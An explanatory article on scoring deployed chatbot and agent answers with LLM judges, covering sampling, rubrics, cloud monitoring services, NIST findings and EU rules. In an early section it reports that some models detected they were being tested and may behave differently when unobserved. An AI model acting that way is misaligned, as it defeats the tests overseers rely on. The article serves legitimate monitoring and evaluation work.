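# Monitoring the quality, safety and grounding of generative model outputs in production

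## What does it mean to monitor a model's answers after release?

Output monitoring means scoring the answers a released AI product gives its users, to learn how good they are and whether they are getting better or worse. The products are chatbots, assistants and agents (programs that can also take actions, such as issuing a refund), all running on large language models. People can read only a small fraction of the conversations in a busy product, so companies now commonly have a second language model do most of the scoring.

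Engineers also test a system before they release it. In an *offline evaluation*, they run it on a fixed set of prompts, often with the right answers written down in advance. In an *online evaluation*, they score answers from *production traffic*, meaning the requests that users send to a released product and the answers they get. This usually covers only a sample of the traffic and happens after the user has received the answer.

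A model that does well in offline tests may still give poor answers in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tests before release take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently when they are not.

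### A wrong answer from a working system

In an invented example, an online shop's support assistant gives 20,000 answers a day. Under the shop's written returns policy, customers may return an item within 30 days of purchase. For each question, the software fetches the relevant part of the policy and passes it to the model with the shop's standing instructions: answer the question in the first sentence, be friendly, stay under 60 words, and offer to pass the customer to a colleague. The shop scores 5% of the answers, or 1,000 a day.

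A customer asks whether she can return a kettle she bought 41 days ago. A correct reply would be, "I'm sorry, but our 30-day return period ended 11 days ago, so we can't take the kettle back. I can pass you to a colleague if you'd like to talk it over." Suppose the assistant instead replies, "Yes, you can! We accept returns for 60 days, so just post the kettle back to us and we'll refund you in full. I can pass you to a colleague if you need a hand."

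Ordinary software monitoring would not flag the 60-day reply. It measures latency (how long the answer takes to arrive), errors (requests that crash or time out) and cost. The 60-day reply, like the correct one, might arrive in two seconds, raise no error and cost a fraction of a cent. These measurements catch many faults in conventional software, where a broken database query raises an error and a broken page fails to load. But a language model can produce a fluent sentence that the policy doesn't support, and that fault lies only in the sentence's meaning. Rao and colleagues trace automated software monitoring through DevOps, which was taking shape by 2008, and MLOps, its later counterpart for machine learning. In their view, these tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

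There is also no correct answer to compare the model's answer with. In an offline test, somebody has already written "no, the period ended 11 days ago" beside the question, but nobody has written an answer to the question the kettle customer just sent in her own words. In some older uses of machine learning, the correct answer eventually becomes known, as when a bank that predicts which borrowers will default later sees who did. A shop seldom learns whether a support answer was right. The customer may complain when the shop refuses her parcel, or she may never write again. Rao and colleagues list missing "ground truth" (trusted correct answers) among the barriers to monitoring, and quote Dolin and colleagues, who describe such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after release.

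The shop does have a *trace*, the stored record of one interaction: the instructions, the user's messages, the retrieved documents, any tool calls and the answer. The trace of the kettle conversation contains both the 30-day policy and the 60-day reply, so anyone who compares the two can find the contradiction. The shop makes this comparison a thousand times a day using a *judge*, a language model prompted to score another model's answer.

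The judge applies a *rubric*, a list of criteria. A static rubric has the same criteria for every answer, such as whether the policy supports every statement about returns. An adaptive rubric is new for each prompt. For the kettle question, one criterion might be that the reply makes clear that 41 days is too late. The *pass rate* is the share of criteria that the judge marks as met, or the share of answers that it passes. If 950 of the day's 1,000 sampled answers pass, the shop's dashboard shows 95%. This is an estimate of the share of answers that were good, because it is based on a sample and the judge makes mistakes.

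### Six dimensions of one reply

A single quality score wouldn't show what went wrong with the kettle reply, so companies usually score several dimensions separately. Six are common, though vendors name and divide them differently. *Instruction adherence* means whether an answer follows the user's request and the operator's standing instructions. *Grounding*, also called groundedness or faithfulness, means whether the documents given to the model support the statements in the answer. The other four have ordinary names.

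| Dimension | What the judge checks | The correct reply | The 60-day reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Is this a helpful answer overall? | Pass | Pass or fail, depending on whether the judge has the policy |
| Safety | Is the content free of dangerous, abusive or illegal material? | Pass | Pass |
| Instruction adherence | Does it follow the customer's request and the shop's instructions? | Pass | Pass |
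| Grounding | Does the policy support what it states? | Pass | Fail |
| Style | Is it friendly and clear? | Pass | Pass |
| Length | Is it under 60 words? | Pass (32 words) | Pass (35 words) |

The 60-day reply passes four or five of the six dimensions, so its average score would be 67% or 83%, even though the one fact the customer asked for is wrong. If the assistant had instead pasted in the whole returns policy, every statement would have been grounded, but the reply would have failed on length and on the instruction to answer in the first sentence.

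Which dimensions a fault counts against depends on how the shop writes its instructions. If the shop had told the assistant to answer only from the returns policy, the 60-day reply would also have failed on instruction adherence, and one fault would have counted twice. Two companies that each report a figure for "instruction adherence" may therefore be measuring different things.

None of the six measures *user harm*, a real loss to a user or a third party, such as lost money or time, damage to health or a bad decision. The kettle customer may pay for postage and wait a fortnight before the shop refuses the refund. The reply that misled her passed on safety, because a typical safety rubric covers things like threats and dangerous instructions, not a wrong number of days. A failed score does not always mean harm either. If she checks the returns page before she goes to the post office, she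 loses only a minute. The scores describe the text, but harm depends on what a person does after reading it, which the trace usually does not record.

### Guardrails and monitors

A *guardrail* is a check that runs before an answer reaches the user and can block or replace it. A *monitor* scores the answer afterwards. The same model can do either job with the same rubric, but the consequences of a mistake are quite different.

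A guardrail that checked the 60-day reply against the policy before the shop sent it might have kept the customer from seeing it. But a guardrail has to check all 20,000 answers, and every customer has to wait while it runs. It can also block good answers by mistake. If nearly all the answers were good and it wrongly blocked 1% of the good ones, almost 200 customers a day would lose a good reply. Engineers therefore have reason to keep guardrails fast and to aim them at a few serious faults.

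A monitor with the same 1% rate of false alarms would wrongly flag about ten of the 1,000 sampled answers, and no customer would notice. It can also take a minute over each answer, using a larger model and a long rubric. But it comes too late to help the kettle customer, and at a 5% sampling rate it would miss her conversation 19 times out of 20. It does give the shop an estimate of how often answers are wrong. If the judge is right that 2% of the sampled answers misstate the policy, then roughly 400 answers a day do so across all traffic, and the shop has a reason to find out why. If a company runs both but samples only delivered answers, the monitor's score is a poor measure of how often the underlying model goes wrong, because it leaves out the blocked answers.

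### The wider field, according to NIST

Scoring answers is one part of a larger subject that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set out to map. Its report by Rao and colleagues (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants from a NIST consortium. (The report puts the total at over 250, although these figures add up to 216.) The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same themes.

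Six categories of monitoring came out of this:

- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended? For the shop, this includes whether the assistant still gives the right return period.
- **Operational:** does the system maintain consistent service? Latency and downtime belong here.
- **Human factors:** is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- **Security:** is the system secure against attacks and misuse, such as a customer who tricks the assistant into handing out discount codes?
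- **Compliance:** does the system adhere to the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does the system promote human flourishing? This covers effects that spread well beyond single conversations.

Output scoring falls mostly under functionality and human factors. Grounding and instruction adherence concern whether the assistant works as intended, while quality, style and length are closer to human factors. Safety is harder to place because a harmful answer may also be a security or compliance issue, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap.

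The report's list of problems is more useful than its categories. Some of the problems apply to every kind of monitoring. Participants complained that they lacked trusted standards and didn't know what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly. One called the measurement of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Others raised concerns about privacy, which matters a lot here because traces contain whatever users typed, and about cost, especially when agents perform long tasks.

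The difficulties under functionality are mainly about method. Besides the missing ground truth, Rao and colleagues list setting baselines and thresholds, detecting gradual decline, and the labour of tracking a system over long periods. The shop would face all of these the first time its pass rate slipped from 95% to 93%, because there is no accepted rule for when such a drop calls for action. The report leaves open how to combine human review with a judge model. Human reviewers cannot keep pace with a fast rollout, but somebody has to check the judge model.

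Human factors have the longest list of problems, and they made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them. Companies know little about what their users intend, how people change their behaviour as they use a system, or who the users are. One participant pointed out that the stakes are different when the users are children or doctors. Asking users directly is of limited help because, as a participant observed, people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Participants also brought up the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Output scoring seems especially prone to it, because the shop can measure an answer's length with one line of code but may have to find out what happened to a parcel to measure user harm.

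All this comes from practitioners' accounts. The organisers took notes but did not record the sessions. The accounts are good evidence of what practitioners found difficult in mid-2025, but they contain no measurements of how well any monitoring method works, and they predate more than a year of new tools.

### The monitoring duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring after release for *high-risk* systems, which include those for sensitive uses such as employment and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty falls on the provider, broadly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and must use the data to check that it still meets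 the Act's requirements. The article prescribes no method of scoring, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a voluntary template. An amending law, which the Official Journal of the European Union published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the core high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. It did not change the date of Article 72, so the monitoring duty formally began on 2 August 2026, and a policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, gives that date for providers of AI in regulated products. But the postponed rules include both the classification of systems as high-risk and the requirements that providers would be checking against, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December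 2027. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply generally come under them only after a significant change of design. The shop's assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, and the Act does not oblige the shop to check whether it gets the return period right. The AI Act Service Desk treats ordinary chatbots as systems with duties of transparency, and according to the National Law Review (2026) the rule that users must be informed they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

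## How are live answers collected, sampled and scored?

The shop could write its own software to pick out answers and send them to a judge, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon now sell this as a cloud service. All three services follow roughly the same steps. They record traces, filter and sample them, score the sample, and write the scores to a store that feeds charts and alerts. The shop's staff then review some of the failures and add them to the offline test set. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes each step of Google's version.

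### From a trace to a test case

The judge can score only what the trace records. Google requires the agent to export two groups of fields in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does. The first group identifies the agent and the conversation, and the second contains the messages sent to the model, its replies, the standing instructions, and the definitions of any tools it could use. Developers who use Google's Agent Development Kit have to turn on message content capture before a monitor can work.

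Retrieved documents have no required field of their own. The shop's software puts the returns policy into the prompt, so the policy should be in the recorded messages. If the developers trimmed it from the record to save space, the judge would have nothing to check "we accept returns for 60 days" against.

The monitor runs on a schedule, typically every 10 minutes. On each run, it queries the stored traces, scores some of them and reports the results. A filter can limit it to part of the traffic, such as slow requests or those that used many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). The company also sets the percentage of traffic to score and the maximum number of samples per run.

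That maximum limits cost, but it can distort the sample. The shop's 20,000 answers a day average about 139 per ten-minute run. At 5%, the monitor would score seven of them, which is within a cap of ten. When traffic triples during a sale, 5% comes to 21 answers, and the cap excludes about half of them. Answers from the sale are then underrepresented in the day's pass rate, even though customers may be asking unusual questions at that time.

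The monitor writes its results to the logs and sends numeric scores to Google's general monitoring system, which charts them. An engineer who opens the kettle trace would find its scores and the judge's reasons beside the conversation. Google also offers alerts by email or Slack when scores drift, though choosing how large a drop should trigger an alert is a separate problem.

A chart can also go blank. Google Cloud's troubleshooting advice covers missing trace fields, filters that match no traffic, and evaluations that fail with an error. A partial failure would be harder to notice. If the monitor scored only 300 of the 1,000 answers it should have scored in a day, a 95% pass rate might describe only the traffic that was easy to record. The shop should chart the number of answers scored as well as the pass rate.

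When a score falls, someone has to read the failed traces. The reviewer first decides whether the judge was right, then looks at where the fault began. If the kettle trace contains the 30-day policy, the model didn't use it. If it contains a passage about delivery charges instead, the search failed to find the right document, and rewriting the model's instructions probably won't help much.

Confirmed failures can then become offline tests. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) recommends adding representative examples of each new failure to the offline set, which is purpose-built and usually small (often a hundred or so cases). AWS's *Evaluating AI Agents*, written with the British car marketplace Motorway, describes a test set for Motorway's vehicle-search agent that grew from 50 cases to 150 in three months as failures came in from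 production. According to the post, the whole evaluation pipeline cut incorrect results from one query in eight to one in 50. This before-and-after comparison comes from a vendor and its customer, and it can't separate the effect of live monitoring from the effects of better testing and of changes to the agent.

Google argues that if a company uses the same metrics before and after release, a drift in production points to a problem with the agent and not with the measurement. Using the same metrics helps, but scores can still differ because the questions do. An offline set full of past failures is harder than ordinary traffic, so the shop's assistant might pass 80% of its offline tests while 95% of its live answers pass, without anything having gone wrong.

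### Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Microsoft's *Monitor agents with the Agent Monitoring Dashboard* describes a rule in its Foundry service that starts an evaluation when the agent completes a response, rather than on a schedule. By default, Foundry allows 100 evaluation runs an hour and skips the rest. At a 5% sampling rate, the shop would exceed this limit whenever it gave more than 2,000 answers in an hour, causing the same distortion as Google's cap.

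Amazon's service, AgentCore, samples complete conversations, which it calls sessions. By default, it samples 10% of sessions and treats a conversation as finished after 15 minutes of inactivity, according to AWS's *Create online evaluation*. Sampling whole sessions lets a judge assess whether the customer eventually got what she came for, which may not be clear from any single answer. For example, the kettle customer might challenge the 60-day reply and receive a correction two messages later. Scoring each answer separately would record one failure and one success, while scoring the whole conversation could show that the assistant corrected its mistake.

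AgentCore is also stricter about changes to scoring. While an evaluation is running, it locks any customer-written judge prompts, so the customer must copy a prompt to change it. Customers can't edit the built-in evaluators, but AWS says in *Evaluators* that it will keep improving them, so the scoring standard may still change without any action by the customer.

| | Google Cloud | Microsoft | AWS |
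|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the scoring | A schedule, typically every 10 minutes | A completed response | 15 minutes without activity (default) |
| What the service samples | Traces | Responses | Sessions |
| Sampling rate | Set by the company | Set by the company | 0.01% to 100%; default 10% |
| Limit on volume | Cap per run, set by the company | 100 runs an hour (default) | Limit on tokens per minute |

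### Checks that can run on every answer

Some checks need only a few lines of code instead of a judge. Code can count the words in a reply, confirm that it has the required format, or search it for a forbidden string such as a staff discount code. AWS's *Build reliable AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* recommends code for such checks, including whether an exact figure from a database appears in the answer. For these, code is faster, cheaper and more reliable than a judge, and cheap enough to run on every production session. The shop can therefore measure length on all 20,000 answers, with no sampling error.

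A simple rule in code can make mistakes when checking replies against the returns policy. Suppose the shop flags any reply that gives a number of days not found in the policy. This would catch the 60-day reply, but it would also flag the correct reply, which mentions that the return period ended 11 days ago, because the number 11 isn't in the policy. It would also miss a reply that told customers they had "two months".

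Small classifiers, which fall between code and judges, are models trained to make one narrow decision, such as whether a message is abusive or which topic it concerns. They are usually cheap enough to run on all traffic, and they handle varied wording better than a string search, but somebody has to train and test a separate one for each decision. Checking whether the policy supports a particular promise about a kettle usually requires a judge, and the shop pays for each answer evaluated.

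### The cost of fifty judge calls

One score may take many calls to the judge model. Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* lists the number of calls for each of its ready-made metrics. The latest versions of these metrics mostly use Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. A team using five of these metrics would make 50 calls for each answer.

| Metric | Calls per answer | Calls a day for 1,000 answers | Calls a day for all 20,000 |
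|---|---|---|---|
| General quality | 6 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| Text quality | 6 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| Instruction following | 6 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| Grounding | 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Safety | 31 | 31,000 | 620,000 |
| Total | 50 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

Google charges its standard rates for these calls and nothing extra for checks written in code. The bill depends on how much text each call involves. If each call used 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, scoring the shop's sample would take 100 million tokens a day and scoring its full traffic would take two billion. The full traffic could also exceed a service's usage limits. AWS's *Evaluate agent performance with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* gives a limit of one million tokens per minute for each account in large regions, which is 1.44 billion a day and too low for the shop's full traffic.

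Safety accounts for 62% of the calls, which seems a poor use of money for a shop whose assistant mostly answers questions about kettles. Checking safety on 1,000 answers takes 31,000 calls. With that many calls, the shop could check grounding on every answer it gives and have 11,000 left over. It could sample at different rates, with one monitor checking grounding on all traffic and another running the full set of metrics on a small sample. This is justified only if the single-call grounding check is accurate enough.

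The cost can also change without the shop changing anything, because Google's software uses the latest version of a metric unless the customer pins an earlier one. The first version of Google's safety metric took 10 calls, and with that version the same five metrics needed 29 calls per answer instead of 50.

### How precise is a sample?

Suppose the judge passes 900 of the day's 1,000 sampled answers. Another random 1,000 from the same day would probably give a slightly different number. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

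margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of answers scored. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 1,000, the margin is 0.019, or about two percentage points either way. The shop can be fairly confident that the judge would have passed between 88% and 92% of all the day's answers. The margin doesn't cover the judge's own mistakes, which a larger sample would repeat.

Precision depends much more on the number of answers scored than on the percentage of traffic. A company with ten times the shop's traffic would get almost the same precision from 1,000 answers, though these would be only 0.5% of its total. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers. To cut it from two points to one, the shop would need to score about 4,000 answers a day and make 200,000 judge calls.

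Estimates are less precise for a single topic. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers ask about warranties. A day's random sample of 1,000 answers will contain about 20 on that topic, and at a 90% pass rate the margin of error is 13 points. That puts the top of the range above 100%, so the formula is unreliable here. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range of about 70% to 97%. Warranty answers could be getting much worse and the shop would have little chance of seeing it in one day's scores. Pooling a week's 140 answers would reduce the margin to about five points, but the shop might then take a week to notice the problem.

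The hamel.dev page advises companies to track these intervals and investigate when the lower end falls below a threshold. This works reasonably well for the overall score. But the warranty sample is so small that, with a threshold of 85%, a company would have to investigate on most days even if the true rate stayed at 90%.

Sampling by session makes the margin wider than the formula suggests. Answers from one conversation tend to share faults, since an assistant that promises 60 days in its first reply may well do so again. If the answers in a conversation always passed or failed together, 1,000 answers from 250 conversations would give only as much information as 250 independent answers, and the margin would be nearly four points instead of two. Real conversations fall between this extreme and full independence. The simplest remedy is to calculate the margin from the differences between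 conversations.

### Stratified and risk-weighted sampling

In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection, so the sample's pass rate estimates the pass rate for all traffic. In a *stratified* sample, the company divides the traffic into groups and decides how many answers to score from each. The shop could use a small classifier to label each question by topic, then score 200 of the day's 400 warranty answers and 800 of the other 19,600. The judge would still score 1,000 answers a day, but at a 90% pass rate, the margin of error for warranties would shrink from about 13 points to about four.

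But the shop can no longer read its overall pass rate straight off the sample. Suppose the judge passes 140 of the 200 warranty answers (70%) and 736 of the other 800 (92%). Together that makes 876 out of 1,000, or 87.6%. This figure is too low, because warranty questions make up 20% of the sample and only 2% of the traffic. Each sampled warranty answer stands for two real ones, and each of the others stands for 24.5. The weighted estimate is

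(140 × 2 + 736 × 24.5) / 20,000 = 91.6%

If the shop switched from random to stratified sampling and forgot the weights, its chart would show a four-point drop overnight even though the assistant hadn't changed. With the weights, the shop gets more detail on warranties, and the margin of error on the overall score grows only from about 1.7 points to 1.8.

*Risk-weighted* sampling applies the same idea to individual answers, giving each one a chance of selection that rises with the likely harm from a mistake. An answer that promises a large refund might have a 50% chance, and one that gives the shop's opening hours a 2% chance. To estimate the overall pass rate, the shop weights each sampled answer by one divided by its chance of selection, so the refund answer counts as two and the opening-hours answer as 50. One failed opening-hours answer would then move the day's estimate by a quarter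 of a point, compared with a tenth of a point in the random sample. Risk-weighting directs more of the judge's time to answers where a mistake would do more harm, but it usually makes the overall score noisier and is not enough for very rare harms.

The weights work only if the company knows each answer's chance of selection, and if that chance is never zero. This is a problem for the "intelligent sampling" that Microsoft offers in preview. According to Microsoft's *Convert agent traces into evaluation datasets (preview)*, the software drops traces with little content, such as single-character messages. It then uses MinHash, a method for finding near-identical texts, to select a varied set. Microsoft calls the result "representative", meaning that it covers the range of things people ask.

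A sample with near-duplicates removed isn't statistically representative. If 3,000 customers ask how long they have to return something and the assistant wrongly tells all of them 60 days, removing near-duplicates could reduce those 3,000 errors to a handful. The pass rate of the remaining answers would then greatly understate the problem. This hardly matters for building a test set, where one good example of the mistake may be enough. But in *Build 2026*, Kohlmeier (2026) also presents the method as a way to monitor quality continuously without paying to evaluate every request. A company that uses it this way should also keep evaluating a simple random sample.

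### What a company may store and read

Monitoring live answers depends on keeping what customers typed. Customers give a support assistant their addresses and order numbers, and sometimes health details, such as the illness that led them to buy a blood-pressure monitor. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may log or read these messages only if it has a legal basis for doing so and tells customers how it uses their data. It may keep only the data it needs for that purpose, and only for as long as it needs it, though the regulation sets no fixed number of days. Health information has stricter rules, and a company that passes personal data to an outside provider for scoring generally needs a contract governing what the provider may do with it.

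The cloud services leave most of these choices to the customer. In Foundry, staff need a specific role to read the logs, and the customer's settings determine how long the data are kept. Google keeps datasets and traces in the customer's project. Amazon stores data in its original region, but its built-in evaluators may run the judge in another region of the same geography. A company that must keep all processing in one region can write custom evaluators, as AWS explains in its post on building reliable agents.

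When a reviewer copies the kettle conversation into the offline test set, a rule that deletes logs after 30 days may delete the original trace but leave the copy. In Foundry, deleting the record of the job that created a dataset doesn't delete the dataset. If the customer later asks the shop to erase her data, someone has to remember that the test set contains a copy, which is easy to overlook.

Companies can reduce the risk by removing personal details before anyone stores or scores a trace, but this may also remove evidence the judge needs. Removing names and addresses does little harm to the scoring. If the filter also removes dates, it could delete the day the customer bought her kettle, and the judge couldn't tell whether she was still within the 30 days. Letting customers opt out of logging can also bias the sample. If people with sensitive problems opt out more often, the sample will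 contain too few of their conversations, and the shop can't correct for that by weighting without knowing how the missing conversations went.

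## How does a judge score overall quality and instruction adherence?

A judge can score a live reply with a static rubric, which is the same for every answer, or an adaptive rubric, which a model writes for each question.

### One scale for every answer

Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* includes a static rubric that rates text quality from 1 to 5. An answer scores 5 if it is "exceptionally clear, coherent, fluent, and concise", fully follows the instructions and stays grounded. An answer scores 3 if it is adequately written and partly follows the instructions, and it may contain minor ungrounded information. An answer scores 1 if it is very poorly written and contains a lot of ungrounded information.

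The reply that promised the kettle customer 60 days doesn't fit any of these levels. It is clear, friendly and short, but its main claim is false. One judge might give it a 4 for the writing and another a 2 for the false claim. The scale combines writing and accuracy as if they got worse together, but language models often write well when they are wrong. A static rubric works better if it covers only one thing, such as clarity. The advantage of a static rubric is that the shop can apply the same definition of a 4 to questions about delivery and returns.

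### Criteria for a single question

Google Cloud recommends adaptive rubrics for most purposes and compares them to unit tests, which are pass-or-fail checks for code. First, a model reads the prompt and lists specific criteria that a good answer should meet. The judge then checks the answer against each criterion and gives a verdict with a reason. The score is the share of criteria that the answer passes. Google's general quality metric uses six model calls. One probably writes the criteria and the other five check the answer, because Google Cloud lists five calls for a similar metric that uses the customer's own criteria.

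For the kettle question, a rubric might have the six criteria below. The table applies them to the two earlier replies and to a curt one: "No. You had 30 days to return it, and they ended 11 days ago."

| Criterion | Correct reply | 60-day reply | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer that she can't return the kettle | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gives the return period as 30 days | Pass | Fail | Pass |
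| Answers the question in the first sentence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Has a friendly tone | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Is under 60 words | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Offers to pass the customer to a colleague | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| **Pass rate** | **100%** | **67%** | **67%** |

The model can write the first two criteria only if the recorded prompt includes the returns policy. Without the policy, the model could require only a clear yes or no and a return period of any length. The 60-day reply has both, so it would score 100%.

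Models also write weaker criteria than people do. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had judges pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. Their accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with criteria written by human experts than with criteria written by models. The models handled explicit instructions well but missed unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, and in many of them the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary support questions.

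The shop can narrow it further by reviewing the criteria. Google lets customers steer the model with written guidelines, such as "never promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow". They can also generate a rubric first, edit it and reuse it. Reuse makes scores more consistent. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replaced open-ended scores with a checklist for each question that every judge had to use. The correlation between different judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. However, judges can agree with each other even when the checklist is bad. The shop can't prepare a checklist for every live question, but it could write one for late returns and use it whenever a customer asks about them.

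### What the pass rate hides

The 60-day reply and the curt reply both score 67% because every criterion counts equally, even though only the 60-day reply could cost the customer money. If the model added a seventh criterion, that the reply should include a greeting, the correct reply would drop to 86% because it has none. A reply that greeted the customer but gave the return period as 40 days could also score 86%.

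Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, show how this can reverse a ranking. In one of their examples, a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In another, an answer gets credit three times for one recommendation because three criteria overlap. They propose giving each criterion a weight:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

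Here *K* is the number of criteria, each *v* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights *w* add up to 1. An ordinary pass rate gives every criterion a weight of 1/*K*. In their method, a model compares the criteria two at a time and picks the more important of each pair. The software then calculates the weights from these choices.

Weighted scores matched human preferences more often on all six of their test sets, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. This gain is modest, and it may be smaller elsewhere because the researchers chose two settings separately for each test set. Comparing each pair of six criteria in both orders also takes 30 extra model calls per question. Setting the weights itself would be cheaper for the shop. If the first two criteria in the table counted three times as much as the others, the 60-day reply would score 40% and the curt one 80%.

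A stricter option is to make some criteria mandatory. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, an answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero, and one that passes them all scores at least 0.40. The 60-day reply would score zero under this rule. But a good answer would also score zero if the judge wrongly failed it on a single mandatory criterion.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests testing any of these schemes by calculating how much of its score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and passing all the others. The answer would keep 83% with six equal criteria, 70% with the shop's weights, and nothing if the failed criterion is mandatory.

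The average pass rate across many answers can also shift when the mix of questions changes. A question about opening hours might have three easy criteria, while a complicated return has ten hard ones. If returns make up more of the traffic in January, the average may fall even though the assistant is answering each type of question as well as before.

An average also doesn't show how the failures are spread. If every answer missed one criterion out of six, the pass rate would be 83% and no answer would be fully right. The same 83% could come from five perfect answers for every one that failed completely. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report results for 14 models on tasks with about seven criteria each. The models met 90.6% of the individual criteria, but the share of tasks on which a model met all of them ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. This gap tends to widen as the number of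 criteria grows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model only if its response passes every criterion, with about 22 per prompt. A model that met each of 22 criteria 98% of the time would meet all of them only 64% of the time, if its failures were independent.

The shop should therefore chart the share of answers that pass every criterion next to the average pass rate. It should also chart its most important criteria separately, starting with whether the answer states the return period correctly.

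### Yes-or-no verdicts or a scale?

A static rubric can also use yes-or-no verdicts, so the shop has to choose between verdicts and a scale with either kind of rubric. An average on a 1-to-5 scale can be hard to interpret. Four answers that each score 4 have the same average as three 5s and a 1, although the second group includes a very bad answer.

The choice of rating scale also affects the score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100. They converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale and compared it with human ratings. The judges' average scores were usually close to people's, differing by a mean of 0.11 points, but changing only the scale could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from the −3 to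 3 scale for toxicity, probably because the judges treated zero as "neutral" rather than as halfway to very toxic.

Finer scales gave slightly smaller errors in that experiment. But *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 on other material, found that models and people agreed most closely on the 0 to 5 scale. No single number of steps seems to be best for every task.

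Yes-or-no verdicts avoid arguments about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and an engineer can see from them what went wrong. But the verdicts still depend on the judge's design. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave judges the correct answer to each question and had them mark another model's answer right or wrong. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average. With a short prompt, 81% of their errors were wrong answers marked right, compared with 52% with a long, detailed prompt. Two judges can therefore be equally accurate but produce different pass rates.

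A yes-or-no verdict also hides a judge's uncertainty. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges that score agents' use of tools and let them answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Two of the judges chose 0.5 for more than a quarter of the records. Converting the scores to yes or no reordered the judges almost completely, partly because the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct.

Judges don't use a middle option very reliably, however. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) had judges mark each instruction as met, partly met or not met. They were worst at recognising partly met instructions, which they more often marked as fully met. Splitting the criterion is usually better. "Explains the return period and offers a colleague" should be two criteria, so that a reply that does only one of these fails the other.

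### Instructions that code can check

A judge can score instruction adherence with the same kinds of rubric, while code or a small classifier handles simpler checks, such as the language of a reply. Of the shop's four standing instructions, code can check only the 60-word limit. The other three need a judge because an assistant can be friendly, answer in the first sentence or offer a colleague's help in many different wordings.

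Vague instructions must be turned into specific criteria before a judge can check them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of a support chatbot that should be "accurate". This could mean that the retrieved documents support every factual claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the chatbot declines to answer when its documents are insufficient.

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on many kinds of criteria. Every judge whose results they broke down by type of criterion had trouble verifying the structure of a response. They suggest that rules in code may work better for this, and Xu and colleagues give the same advice for format in general.

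Some instructions concern what the assistant does and can't be checked from the reply. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually, which leaves no sign in the final text. Similarly, the shop might tell its assistant to look up the order before discussing a refund. If the trace recorded tool calls, it would show whether the assistant did this, and code can check for a single lookup. Judging a long series of actions is harder. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with human reviewers on 200 examples from coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as one on file reading, but struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

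### How well do models follow instructions?

The early benchmarks used only instructions that code could check. IFEval, from 2023, had 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as word limits. Leading models now score close to 100% on it, so researchers have moved on to longer conversations with several instructions at once.

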